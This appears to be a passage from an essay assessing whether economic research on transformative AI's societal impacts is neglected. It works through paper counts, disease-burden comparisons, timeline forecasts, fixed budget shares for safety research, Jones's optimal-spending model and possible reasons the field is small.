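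This claim is partly about a different field, because Becker's first two questions concern the speed of AI progress, which isn't the subject of impacts research. Someone could agree that economists neglect timelines and still think that enough of them study taxes and wages after automation, or think the reverse.

Becker's objection to studying present-day AI also has exceptions. The projects he recommends include randomised trials of how AI affects technical work and repeated surveys of the same workers' productivity, both of which would study AI that already exists. He values them because, unlike a trial in a call centre, they would help show whether AI is speeding up its own development.

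Cunningham writes in *Taking AGI Literally* (2026 draft) that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything humans can. This is one person's recollection, though he had little reason to exaggerate it. If his experience is common, counting the economists who study AI would greatly overstate how many study transformative AI.

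Economists also seem to have no standard model of AI's economic impact that most of them would start from and then adjust. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), written after an AI conference in October 2025, lists what the discussions there had shown to be missing, including theories of what AI systems can do, better ways of measuring it, and forecasts of economic impacts, which a standard model would supply.

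The spread of existing results supports the same conclusion. Wynne and Derr's preferred path adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. At the other extreme, Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes a model in which the economy grows by 50 percent in 2032. That result depends on the assumption that AI will soon replace people in research and development. The model also omits most of the obstacles that slow an economy down, which are the subject of Ben Jones's chapter in the NBER volume. Researchers don't yet have an accepted model that could settle such differences.

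The lack of a standard model fits Becker's description of a shallow field, but it would also fit a field where the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the rival models. More researchers would help if the field is shallow, but they might only produce more models if the problem is weak evidence.

### The case for studying present-day AI

An economist could answer Becker that the profession studies labour markets and how AI spreads through an economy because it can do so rigorously now. The reader who cited the Dallas Fed similarly argued that models of a transformed economy are informed speculation, because nobody has data on one.

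Present-day studies can also be directly relevant to transformative AI. If adoption is slow, even very capable systems will change the economy gradually and governments will have time to respond. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore ask in their white paper what determines the speed of adoption in different industries and countries. Employment records could give early warning. Brynjolfsson and ADP Research run a dashboard that tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. According to Lichtenberg, it shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4 percent a year, while the labour market as a whole looks stable.

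But the present-day evidence is less settled than this argument implies. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, analysed five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. Two use records of what people do with AI products, and the others use experts' judgements, ChatGPT's own ratings and the skills employers ask for in job advertisements. The measures differ most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey described in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, economists were almost evenly divided on whether AI was already reducing employment.

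These disagreements are a reason to do more present-day research, because better data could resolve them. They also show that having data doesn't guarantee a clear answer.

A more serious problem is that results about today's AI may not apply to transformative AI. An assistant that makes a tax preparer faster can raise her wage, while a system that does her whole job can eliminate that wage. A precise estimate of the first effect may therefore give the wrong sign for the second. Theory can help even without data. Restrepo's conclusion that labour's share of income approaches zero follows from assumptions he states, so anyone who doubts it can say which assumption they reject.

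The argument from rigour justifies much present-day research, but it doesn't show that economists have the right mix. Some economists could model transformative AI while others collect data, and the two kinds of work need partly different skills. One can count how much of each economists now do.

### How to count the papers

Nobody appears to have published a count showing what share of economics papers on AI model transformative AI. A good starting point is the list of new working papers on AI that RePEc, an index of economics research, issues in most weeks. The eleven issues of RePEc's *Report NEP-AIN* from 4 May to 27 July 2026 list 207 papers, or about 19 each. At that pace, RePEc would list roughly 800 a year.

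The lists have become longer. In May 2025 they had roughly 11 papers each, according to RePEc's *Artificial Intelligence*. By comparison, the number of new economics papers on arXiv grew by about 19 percent a year between 2024 and 2026, as paulgp calculates in *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*. Economic research on AI of every kind is therefore probably growing much faster than economics as a whole.

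The next step is to take a random sample, say 200 papers from a full year, and have two people sort them independently into four groups:

1. Papers that assume transformative AI, such as Restrepo's.
2. Papers on existing AI that would be much more useful if AI became transformative, such as Manning and Aguirre's.
3. Papers on existing AI only. RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists one on how training with AI improves workers' productivity.
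4. Papers that use AI as a research tool, for example to run surveys.

A keyword search can't replace the two readers. In a March 2026 speech, the Philadelphia Fed (2026) describes a scenario in which AI is "truly transformative", but this only means that productivity grows noticeably faster than 2.25 percent a year. A search for "transformative" would include this speech but miss Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's chapter, whose title refers only to AI, digital platforms and information.

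The sample must also cover a whole year, because papers from one conference tend to appear together. Two of the first three papers in RePEc's *Report NEP-AIN-2025-10-13* (2025) are chapters of the NBER volume. In the report three weeks later, the first five papers were all about existing AI or its use in research. The first three in RePEc's *Report NEP-AIN-2026-06-22* (2026) are about people's trust in AI and their reactions to systems whose workings they can't see. Someone who read only the October list would greatly overestimate the share of papers on transformative AI.

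Suppose that 10 of the 200 papers assume transformative AI (the 10 is made up). The share is then 5 percent, with a margin of error from about 3 to 9 percent. That means around 40 papers a year, and possibly anything from 20 to 70. If each paper takes one person half a year of full-time work, the 40 papers represent the full-time work of about 20 economists. That would be one in 2,000 of the 40,000 economists in Pritchett's estimate, and would give a neglectedness score of 9.4.

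The assessor should then estimate how much the lists miss by checking how many of the NBER volume's sixteen chapters they include. If RePEc listed only twelve, the estimate would rise from 40 papers to about 53. Even this correction might be too small, because work by well-known economists at the NBER is unusually easy to find.

Doing the same for 2024 would show whether the share of papers on transformative AI has risen. If it has stayed at 5 percent, the subject has grown only because economists now write more about AI in general.

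## Comparing the effort with the importance of the subject

The next step is to compare the counts of papers, people and money with what is at stake. This is easiest for diseases, because health statisticians already measure how much harm each disease does.

### Research and the burden of disease

Cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis, according to Coefficient Giving, but it gets about 100 times as much research funding (over $80 billion a year, compared with $800 million). Cancer research therefore gets about 12.5 times as much money per death.

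In the formula used earlier, the value of the next dollar is importance times tractability, divided by current resources. If deaths measure importance, tuberculosis has an eighth of the importance of cancer and a hundredth of the resources. The next dollar would therefore do 12.5 times as much good in tuberculosis research only if doubling the research would solve the same share of both problems. If doubling cancer research would solve 12.5 times as large a share, the next dollar would do as much good in either field. The gap in funding per death shows how many times more tractable cancer would have to be to justify the present split.

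Deaths are a crude measure, since they ignore the patient's age and any illness that doesn't kill. Many researchers instead use disability-adjusted life years, which count the years of healthy life lost to a disease. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe et al., 2020) compares this measure for 134 diseases in 2010 with the number of papers published on them from 2010 to 2014. Diseases that affect rich countries more, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's, accounted for 13 percent of the healthy years lost and 34 percent of the papers. Diseases found almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria, accounted for 14 percent of the healthy years lost but 4 percent of the papers. For each healthy year lost, the first group had about ten times as many papers as the second.

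Some of this gap may come from the data, because the database they used covers journals and authors in poorer countries less well. But even an accurately measured gap would not prove that researchers study the wrong things, and Yegros-Yegros and colleagues say that we should not expect research to match disease burden one to one. Women still die of treatable complications in childbirth because they lack access to care, which another biomedical study would not give them. Researchers also have reason to choose problems they expect to make progress on.

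The measure of burden is also flawed because it includes only the harm that remains after treatment. If research produces a drug that keeps most patients healthy, the burden falls and the disease starts to look over-researched.

A gap between a problem's importance and the effort devoted to it is much more persuasive when there is also a demonstrable way to close it. Lead poisoning kills more than 1.5 million people a year, but Coefficient Giving found that philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million on it, about a hundredth of what went to some diseases with a similar burden. It also found evidence that prevention works. After a 2019 study detected lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the authorities acted, and blood lead levels fell by roughly 30 percent.

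### When importance depends on a forecast

The importance of tuberculosis is largely documented, because the disease is killing people now. Since transformative AI doesn't exist yet, the importance of studying its impacts depends on disputed estimates of how likely each scenario is and how valuable good preparation would be in it.

Suppose good preparation would be worth $1 trillion if transformative AI arrives within ten years, and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance of arrival by then is 10 percent should value preparation at $100 billion, and someone who thinks it is 50 percent should value preparation at $500 billion. The case for research is five times as strong for the second person.

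Suppose two assessors disagree about current effort. One counts only dedicated researchers and gets $6 million a year, the low estimate from the earlier count. The other also counts relevant work in universities, ministries and central banks, and gets $600 million (a made-up figure). The table shows how much is at stake for each dollar of current annual effort.

| Chance of transformative AI within ten years | Effort of $6 million a year | Effort of $600 million a year |
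|---|---|---|
| 10% | $17,000 | $170 |
| 50% | $83,000 | $830 |

Someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely but accepts the low count should consider the field 20 times as neglected, relative to the stakes, as someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance but accepts the high count. Much of the disagreement about whether impacts research is neglected may therefore be about what to count. As with any broader definition of the field, an assessor who reaches $600 million by including research on today's chatbots must also add the value of that research to the stakes.

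The fivefold difference also depends on preparation being worthless if transformative AI doesn't arrive. A plan for taxing something other than wages might still be useful in an ageing society. If preparation were worth $100 billion without transformative AI, its expected value would be $190 billion at a 10 percent chance of transformative AI and $550 billion at a 50 percent chance, which is less than three times as much.

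Expecting transformative AI soon can also make research less tractable. A three-year study of how displaced workers find new jobs is little help to a government that has to act within two years. Someone who now expects transformative AI sooner than before should raise the importance score, but may have to lower the tractability score for slow projects.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The best-known forecasts of fast AI progress come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. They estimate when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's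 timelines slightly further. An Automated Coder is not yet transformative AI, but anyone who expects one by 2028 would presumably think transformative AI more likely than not by 2036.

Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports that they give a median probability of 80 percent that artificial general intelligence will arrive this century and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2047. Together these figures imply a roughly 40 percent chance by 2047. If that chance were spread evenly over time, a little under 20 percent would fall within the next ten years. Superforecasters still expect AI to improve, and think that by 2028 it will probably succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert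 eight hours.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 47 percent chance to moderate progress, in which AI could, for example, run semi-autonomous laboratories.

A range of 10 to 50 percent therefore covers the slower forecasts but probably not the fastest. Raising the chance from 10 to 90 percent would make the case for research nine times as strong, and even certainty would make it only ten times as strong. Lowering the chance, however, can weaken the case by any factor. If a sceptic puts the chance at 1 percent, the case is one-fiftieth as strong as it is at 50 percent, a difference that matters as much as most disagreements about the size of the field.

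Survey figures need careful interpretation because on some questions forecasters predict what a panel of experts will later conclude. Expecting a fifth of the panel to judge that progress was rapid is not the same as giving rapid progress a 20 percent chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on an earlier survey after readers pointed out a problem of this kind, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

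People who agree on the probability can still disagree about the stakes. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist surveyed expected annual US economic growth of 3.5 percent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, while the median AI expert expected 5.3 percent. An economy doubles in about 20 years at the first rate and in about 13 at the second.

Both growth rates are far below the 30 percent that some economists have proposed as the threshold for transformative AI. The surveyed economists' forecast is even below the 4 percent average of the post-war boom, although in the rapid scenario of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In their written answers, economists attributed their low forecasts partly to the time firms take to adopt new technology. On this view, the 14 percent is the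 chance of a large advance in AI's capabilities, and the chance that AI transforms society by 2030 is lower.

### The ratio to AI investment

Because the stakes are hard to estimate, people often judge research on AI's dangers against something easier to measure, such as investment in AI itself. Singapore organised the May 2026 meeting behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) to drive investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with advances in AI capabilities. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) likewise contrasts the "vast resources" that go into making AI more powerful with the 1 to 3 percent of AI publications that concern safety.

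Like a share of papers, the ratio of spending on impacts research to investment in AI is a poor guide to how much impacts research there should be. Suppose the field spends $50 million a year and companies invest $500 billion in AI, a ratio of one to 10,000. If higher chip prices doubled that investment, the ratio would halve, even though there would be no new questions about pensions or wages to study. If AI instead became cheaper to build, investment might fall, which would raise the ratio just as AI's effects on society were spreading faster.

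When investment in AI rises steeply, investors probably expect AI to have large effects, and there may be less time to prepare. This is a reason for an assessor to raise their estimate of the probability or the stakes, but the ratio adds nothing once they have done so.

The ratio is more informative for technical safety research than for research on societal impacts, because technical safety research uses the same chips as the rest of AI development and has to test each new system. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among improving its AI, making it safer and serving customers, so more for safety leaves less for one of the other two. An economist studying what would replace a tax on wages needs almost no computing power.

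### A fixed share of the budget

Some funders and campaigners specify the share that safety or social research should get. The best-documented case is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. In 1988 James Watson, who led the American side at the National Institutes of Health, announced that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), the share began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991, and in 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum. The Department of Energy, the other American agency in the project, set aside 3 percent.

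The programme continued after the project ended, and its annual budget grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020. The budget for the 2023 fiscal year was $23.53 million, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

Nothing in this history suggests that anyone calculated the 5 percent share from the questions that needed answers. Some participants and observers regarded the money as a "political tax" that Watson was willing to pay so that the science could go ahead. In 1996 the sociologist Troy Duster, then the temporary chair of the programme's working group, called it absurd to spend 95 percent on science and 5 percent on its consequences and asked, "What about 50:50?", but he had no calculation either. Other countries later chose similar shares, including the Netherlands, whose government earmarked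 4 percent of a €189 million genomics budget in 2001. But according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues*, the American programme became a model for others, so their similar shares are not independent evidence that 5 percent was right.

The history of the ELSI programme is better evidence for protecting a budget than for setting it at any particular share. Dolan and colleagues say that before the programme there was almost no literature on how to think about a new technology's social effects, apart from some narrow assessments and sociological studies. They credit ELSI research with contributing to policies including the 2008 law against genetic discrimination. They belong to a centre that the programme funds, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they also describe the programme's failures. By 2000 the programme had produced very few legal, philosophical,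 sociological or economic analyses. One chair of its working group resigned in 1996, complaining of interference by the genome centre, which controlled the money.

The shares proposed for AI are much larger. Bengio and colleagues call on big technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Most of the work they list is technical, such as making systems honest and finding out what goes on inside them. Two items, assessing risk in its societal context and making society more resilient to misuse, overlap with impacts research. They defend the share by pointing to the size of the risks and arguing that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. That is a good argument for spending more, but it doesn't show why the share should be a third rather than a quarter or a half.

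The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a legal minimum for the share of computing power that companies use for safety research. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would result if companies secretly used all of it to make their AI more capable, and later rise to about 25 percent. Companies would have to publish the results, which would remove most of the incentive to pass off other work as safety research.

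| Share | Of what | For what |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, later at least 5% | Budget of the American genome centre | Ethical, legal and social research |
| 4% | Dutch genomics budget, 2001 | Ethical, social, economic, psychological and legal research |
| 20%, over four years | Computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023 | Keeping superintelligent AI under control |
| 5%, rising to 25% | Computing power of leading AI companies | Published safety research |
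| At least a third | AI research budgets of large companies and public funders | Safety and ethical use |

A percentage that suits one research budget can be absurd for another. The Human Genome Project was expected to cost about $3 billion over 15 years, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995), so 5 percent of its budget would be $10 million a year. If companies spend $100 billion a year on AI research and development, 5 percent is $5 billion, enough to pay about 33,000 economists $150,000 each. That is most of the world's economists, by Pritchett's estimate.

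A constant share can still be a practical rule when nobody knows enough to choose a better one. In Gan's model, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. The gain from safety research depends on the assumed starting risk. Moving computing power from customers to safety, with more of it moved early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Gan doesn't present these figures as forecasts.

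### A model of optimal spending

Economists can also calculate how much should be spent on a problem from how much is at stake. Jones (2025) does this for the risk that AI kills everyone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American government agencies value a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the American economy's annual output per person of $85,000.

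In the model, people give up some consumption now to make it more likely that they survive to enjoy the future. They should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much in extra safety as it would have been in consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the probability of extinction, and v is the value of people's remaining life, measured in years of their present consumption. The elasticity η measures how effectively spending reduces the risk. If 1 percent more spending lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percent of its current level, η is 0.01. With that elasticity, a δ of 1 percent and a v of 180, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP a year.

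In the full model, the elasticity changes with spending. Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before, and some risk remains however much people spend. Jones solved the model for one set of baseline values and then for 10 million random combinations.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nothing is spent | 1% | 0–2% |
| Part of that risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
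| Part of the removable risk that one year's whole GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent across the simulations. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent. These results all assume that people place no value on future generations. If people valued one future generation of the same size as the present one, the best level of spending in the baseline case would rise to 29.5 percent.

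Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. For example, if the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent and the other baseline values are unchanged, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. The simulations therefore show how often the ranges Jones chose imply that the world should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, which is different from a two-in-three chance that it should. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't tell anyone exactly what the right number is.

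The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The rough calculation, with an assumed elasticity of 0.01, gave 1.8 percent of GDP. In the baseline solution the elasticity is 0.275, which accounts for most of the rise to 15.8 percent. Jones considers a wide range for the effectiveness of spending because there are no data on how much each dollar reduces extinction risk.

His model covers any means of reducing the risk of extinction, including technical work, so its percentages can't serve as a target for research on societal impacts. The world could follow his advice and spend 8 percent of GDP on reducing that risk without funding any research on wages or political power.

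The method transfers, and it closely resembles the formula for importance, tractability and neglectedness. A field is the right size when the next dollar spent on it produces one dollar of benefit. If returns are logarithmic, this happens when spending equals importance times tractability. If spending is lower, the field gets too little for its importance.

To apply this to impacts research, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the United States handles the arrival of transformative AI badly, and that this would cost each American as much as one year's income. Suppose also that 1 percent more spending on preparation lowers that chance by 0.01 percent of its current level, as in Jones's rough calculation. Americans should then spend about 0.1 percent of their income on preparation, which is $85 each, or about $29 billion a year for 340 million people. If the chance were 50 percent, they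 should spend about $145 billion a year.

Most of that money would go to retraining, income support and new institutions. If research alone is a hundredth as effective as that spending, the right amount for research falls to $290 million a year at a 10 percent chance. The highest earlier estimate of annual research spending was $190 million, so the field would be about two-thirds of the right size. If the low estimate of $6 million is correct, the field would be almost 50 times too small. If research is a thousandth as effective, the right amount is $29 million, and the field could be too small or too large, depending on which estimate is correct.

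## Finding out why the field is small

Even if spending on impacts research is far too low for what is at stake, the shortfall is a good sign for a potential funder or researcher only if the reason for it doesn't apply to them. A charitable foundation, for example, can pay for research that companies avoid because they can't sell the results. But it has no advantage on a question that no known method can answer.

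Ageing contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, but according to 80,000 Hours, few institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. That is a strong argument against working on it now, though the problem's size and neglect could still outweigh the difficulty.

The table lists possible explanations for the small size of impacts research. Several could be true at once.

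| Proposed cause | What would confirm it | Who could still do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can sell the results | Companies pay for research on AI use but not on pensions or taxes | Governments and donors |
| The benefits go to future people and other countries | Topics that matter to a country's own voters get much more work | Donors who care about everyone |
| There are no data on systems that don't exist yet | Research grows where data appear and stays rare elsewhere | Theorists and historians |
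| Journals are slower than AI progress | Researchers avoid topics that date quickly | People who don't need journal articles |
| Speculative work harms careers | Its authors get fewer citations, jobs or grants than similar colleagues | People with secure posts |
| AI companies hold the data | Output rises after a company releases data | Anyone whose question needs no usage data |
| Researchers doubt that transformative AI is near | Those who expect it soon work on it far more than those who don't | Anyone with good reason to disagree |
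| Nobody can answer the questions yet | Serious attempts produce nothing usable | Nobody, for now |

### Whether someone else would do it

80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people trying to do good would solve a problem anyway. It also asks whether the field is new or lies between two disciplines, and whether somebody else would step in.

Markets supply some economic research on AI. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users send three times as many requests to large reasoning models as they did seven months earlier. OpenAI sells those models, so it has a commercial reason to track their use. In The Indian Express' *India is poised to lead global AI adoption*, OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, says his job requires him to stick close to the data on how people use AI. But nobody can charge much for a better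 way to finance pensions, because any government can copy the idea once it is public. Anthropic's $200 million research fund is an exception, since it covers lasting unemployment and taxes on AI. A company might pay for such research to win goodwill or influence policy, but it could stop when the research no longer serves those goals.

Governments can use research that has no commercial market, but much of the research they produce is about the present. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effects on jobs and productivity so far look small, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, more than thirty firms, including BT and Rolls-Royce, have agreed to share workplace data with a new institute that will employ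 civil servants and outside economists. The institute also plans to commission research, so it might fund some projects that a donor is considering.

A government has less reason to fund work whose benefits go abroad or to people not yet born. Some evidence fits this explanation. The guide for economists discussed earlier called AI's effects on low-income countries particularly neglected, and the NBER volume had no chapter on geoeconomics. But only one of its sixteen chapters was about taxes, which matter to voters everywhere. So this can explain why some topics get less attention than others, but not why the whole field is small.

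Donors have now pledged $950 million, including a substantial amount for research on AI and society. That the field is small because other donors have overlooked it is therefore a weaker explanation than it was two years ago.

Impacts research is new and spread across disciplines, and 80,000 Hours expects academia to neglect such areas. For example, researchers would need economics, computer science and political theory to work out whether a government could stay in power without the cooperation of its workers if AI did their jobs. The falling share of societal AI research on arXiv by teams with social scientists suggests that such combinations are rare. But this explanation may not apply everywhere. *Neglectedness is not enough* argues that problems such as international conflict and forecasting have no good reason to be neglected, because existing disciplines would promptly reward progress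 on them. It calls such problems superficially neglected and suggests they may need only a push into the mainstream. Similarly, a public finance journal could publish a model of taxation without wages.

Economists can also change subject quickly. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026), which draws on The Economist, reports that two months into the COVID pandemic almost a third of NBER papers dealt with its effects. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, bank runs went from a niche topic to a mainstream one within months. Economists have turned to AI more slowly, and in 2024 the NBER still had more papers on COVID than on AI. One reason Exame gives is that AI's effects are hard to see, since average unemployment in rich countries is about the same as when ChatGPT appeared.

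If unemployment rose sharply, many economists would probably start studying it. A donor who pays in 2026 for a study that others would have done in 2030 therefore only gets it done four years sooner. Those four years matter little if the study only explains what has already happened, but they could matter a great deal if a government needs that long to rebuild its tax system.

### Missing data and slow journals

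Transformative AI doesn't exist, so nobody can measure its effect on wages, but research on existing AI grows as data arrive. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced a revised version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" with a larger data set. The paper found no widespread displacement, but it did find that an employment gap for young workers had widened to 19 percent.

Funders can strengthen the preference for what is measurable. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange asked for researchers with strong empirical skills and required proposals to explain how OpenAI's tools could help answer the question, according to La Tercera's *Chileno es seleccionado por OpenAI para medir el impacto económico*. Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses* says the programme emphasises evidence-based analysis rather than theoretical debate. A theorist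 modelling an economy without wages needs no usage data, but she would struggle to get money from a programme like this.

Slow publication is a less convincing explanation. By the time a study of a chatbot has passed peer review, people may be using a very different one, so the delay should discourage research on existing AI most. A model of how to tax capital, by contrast, doesn't go out of date when a company releases a new product. Yet there is much more research on existing AI than on transformative AI.

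Researchers can also avoid the delay by releasing working papers. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026 and released it this way the same year. Journals may still matter to junior academics, whose promotion often depends on them. An assessor could test this by checking whether people with permanent posts write an unusually large share of the work on transformative AI. They might also do so because junior academics fear damage to their reputations, so the assessor would have to ask junior academics which of the two worries them.

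### Why scientists ignore some human genes

Geneticists have a complete list of the genes they could study, so they can measure what they leave out. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* reports that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature or known function. The paper examines whether this is due to researchers' habits or to unusual properties of the genes.

For *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) collected 430 features of each of 12,948 human genes, such as its length and how active it is in different tissues. They trained a statistical model on 90 percent of the genes, used it to predict the number of papers on the other 10 percent, and repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 0 means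 no relation and 1 means an identical order. With only 15 of the features, the correlation was 0.61. Other scientists had already suspected that these 15 affect how easily a gene can be studied with older methods.

Past attention also mattered. Genes that scientists had described by 1991 made up 16 percent of the total but accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015. Adding the number of papers on related genes in animals and other organisms to the model raised the correlation to 0.87.

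Scientists did favour important genes, but by more than the evidence of importance would justify. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as an association with a disease or other trait, but received about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes. The features also predicted how the US National Institutes of Health divided its funding, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding everything known about the genes' links to disease raised this only to 0.73.

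Technical difficulty probably caused much of the neglect at first, but no longer explained most of it. About 27 percent of the genes had never had a full publication of their own, but data that could guide an experiment already existed for 83 percent of them. One gene had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, but nobody followed it up until shortly before the study. Even grants meant for exploratory research reproduced the usual imbalance, in which 5 percent of genes account for half of all papers.

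Researchers didn't immediately break this habit in an emergency either. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that early work on the disease overlooked genes that large experiments had pointed to, unless scientists had already studied those genes for other reasons. It cautioned that follow-up studies might still come.

Stoeger and colleagues suggested that work on obscure genes could put junior scientists' careers at risk. A follow-up study looked for one such penalty and didn't find it. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 909 large experiments of four kinds. One group of 148 experiments detected changes in the activity of 18,295 genes, but the titles and abstracts of the papers reporting them named only 161, most of them already well studied. The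 neglected genes therefore appeared in the data, but the scientists left them out when they wrote up the results.

Since 2001, however, papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. In the large experiments, naming an obscure gene seemed to make no significant difference to citations. Richardson and colleagues conclude that the fear of fewer citations had some basis around 2000 but no longer does. This doesn't rule out a penalty in hiring or grants. Scientists may also publish on an obscure gene only when the result is unusually good, which would raise those papers' average citations.

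Stoeger and colleagues suspect that the same pattern exists in other sciences, but they give only one example, mathematicians' long neglect of infinitely rough curves. Impacts research also has no equivalent of the gene list and no independent measure of which questions matter. An assessor can still look, as they did, for questions that few people study even though the obstacle to studying them has gone. If a treasury's records and standard economic models are enough to estimate how much revenue a government would lose to automation, and hardly anyone has done it, then difficulty doesn't explain why so few people work on the question.

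The assessor can also measure a reputational penalty instead of assuming one, by comparing citations of economists' papers on transformative AI with citations of the same economists' other papers from the same year. The support of sixteen Nobel laureates for *We Must Act Now* has probably made the subject safer to study, though laureates always risked less than doctoral students.

### Undone science

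Sociologists use "undone science" for research that social movements or civil society groups consider worthwhile but that nobody has funded or finished. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) combines four studies of it. The paper argues that political and industrial elites set the agenda for most funding, so research tends to reflect the interests of privileged groups, and knowledge that would help those groups' critics often doesn't exist.

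Controversy, as well as a lack of money, can keep researchers from studying a question. In one of the four studies, interviewers asked 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they avoided because it was too contentious. The researchers mentioned unwritten rules more often than formal ones, and had learned these by seeing a colleague attacked. Some who studied alcoholism wanted to run trials that taught alcoholics to drink in moderation, but thought that campaigns for total abstinence had made such trials taboo. The interviewers chose fields to show the range of such experiences, so the study doesn't measure how common they are. For impacts research, a funder could ask economists in confidence which questions about AI they have dropped, and why.

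In another of the studies, on chemicals that contain chlorine, campaigners argued that regulators could never test tens or hundreds of thousands of substances one at a time, so this research was "undoable" rather than just undone. Frickel and colleagues point out that calls for more research on individual chemicals then support a regulatory system that keeps failing. Impacts research could have the same problem. It may be impossible to predict how many jobs each occupation will lose to future AI, and a government that waits for the prediction will act too late. Economists can already study forms of income support that would work whichever jobs disappear.

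People also disagree about which research is missing. In the British breast cancer movement, a marginal group wanted more research on environmental causes, while many others trusted scientists to set priorities. Economists disagree about priorities too. Becker, for example, dismisses research on "yesterday's AI". According to *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, David Hess, one of Frickel's co-authors, proposes setting aside part of public research funding for a competition to identify undone science. Such a competition would show whether people outside impacts research see the same gaps as those inside it.

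The concept only partly fits impacts research. Frickel and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply across fields, and three of their four cases come from health and environmental science. Calls for more impacts research now come from eminent economists and AI companies as well as outsiders. But another pattern may be relevant. *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* reports that where research on a technology's risks is missing, there is often much more industry-funded research supporting its safety and effectiveness.

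### Data that only AI companies have

AI companies know far more than outsiders about how people use their products, and they are hiring economists who could interpret the data. Anthropic has recruited Korinek, and Google DeepMind has recruited Alex Imas from the University of Chicago, according to Exame. Relatively junior positions at these companies can pay $300,000 a year, and senior researchers can earn up to $925,000. Exame quotes Acemoglu, who hopes the companies don't want economists merely to promote their views or add to the hype.

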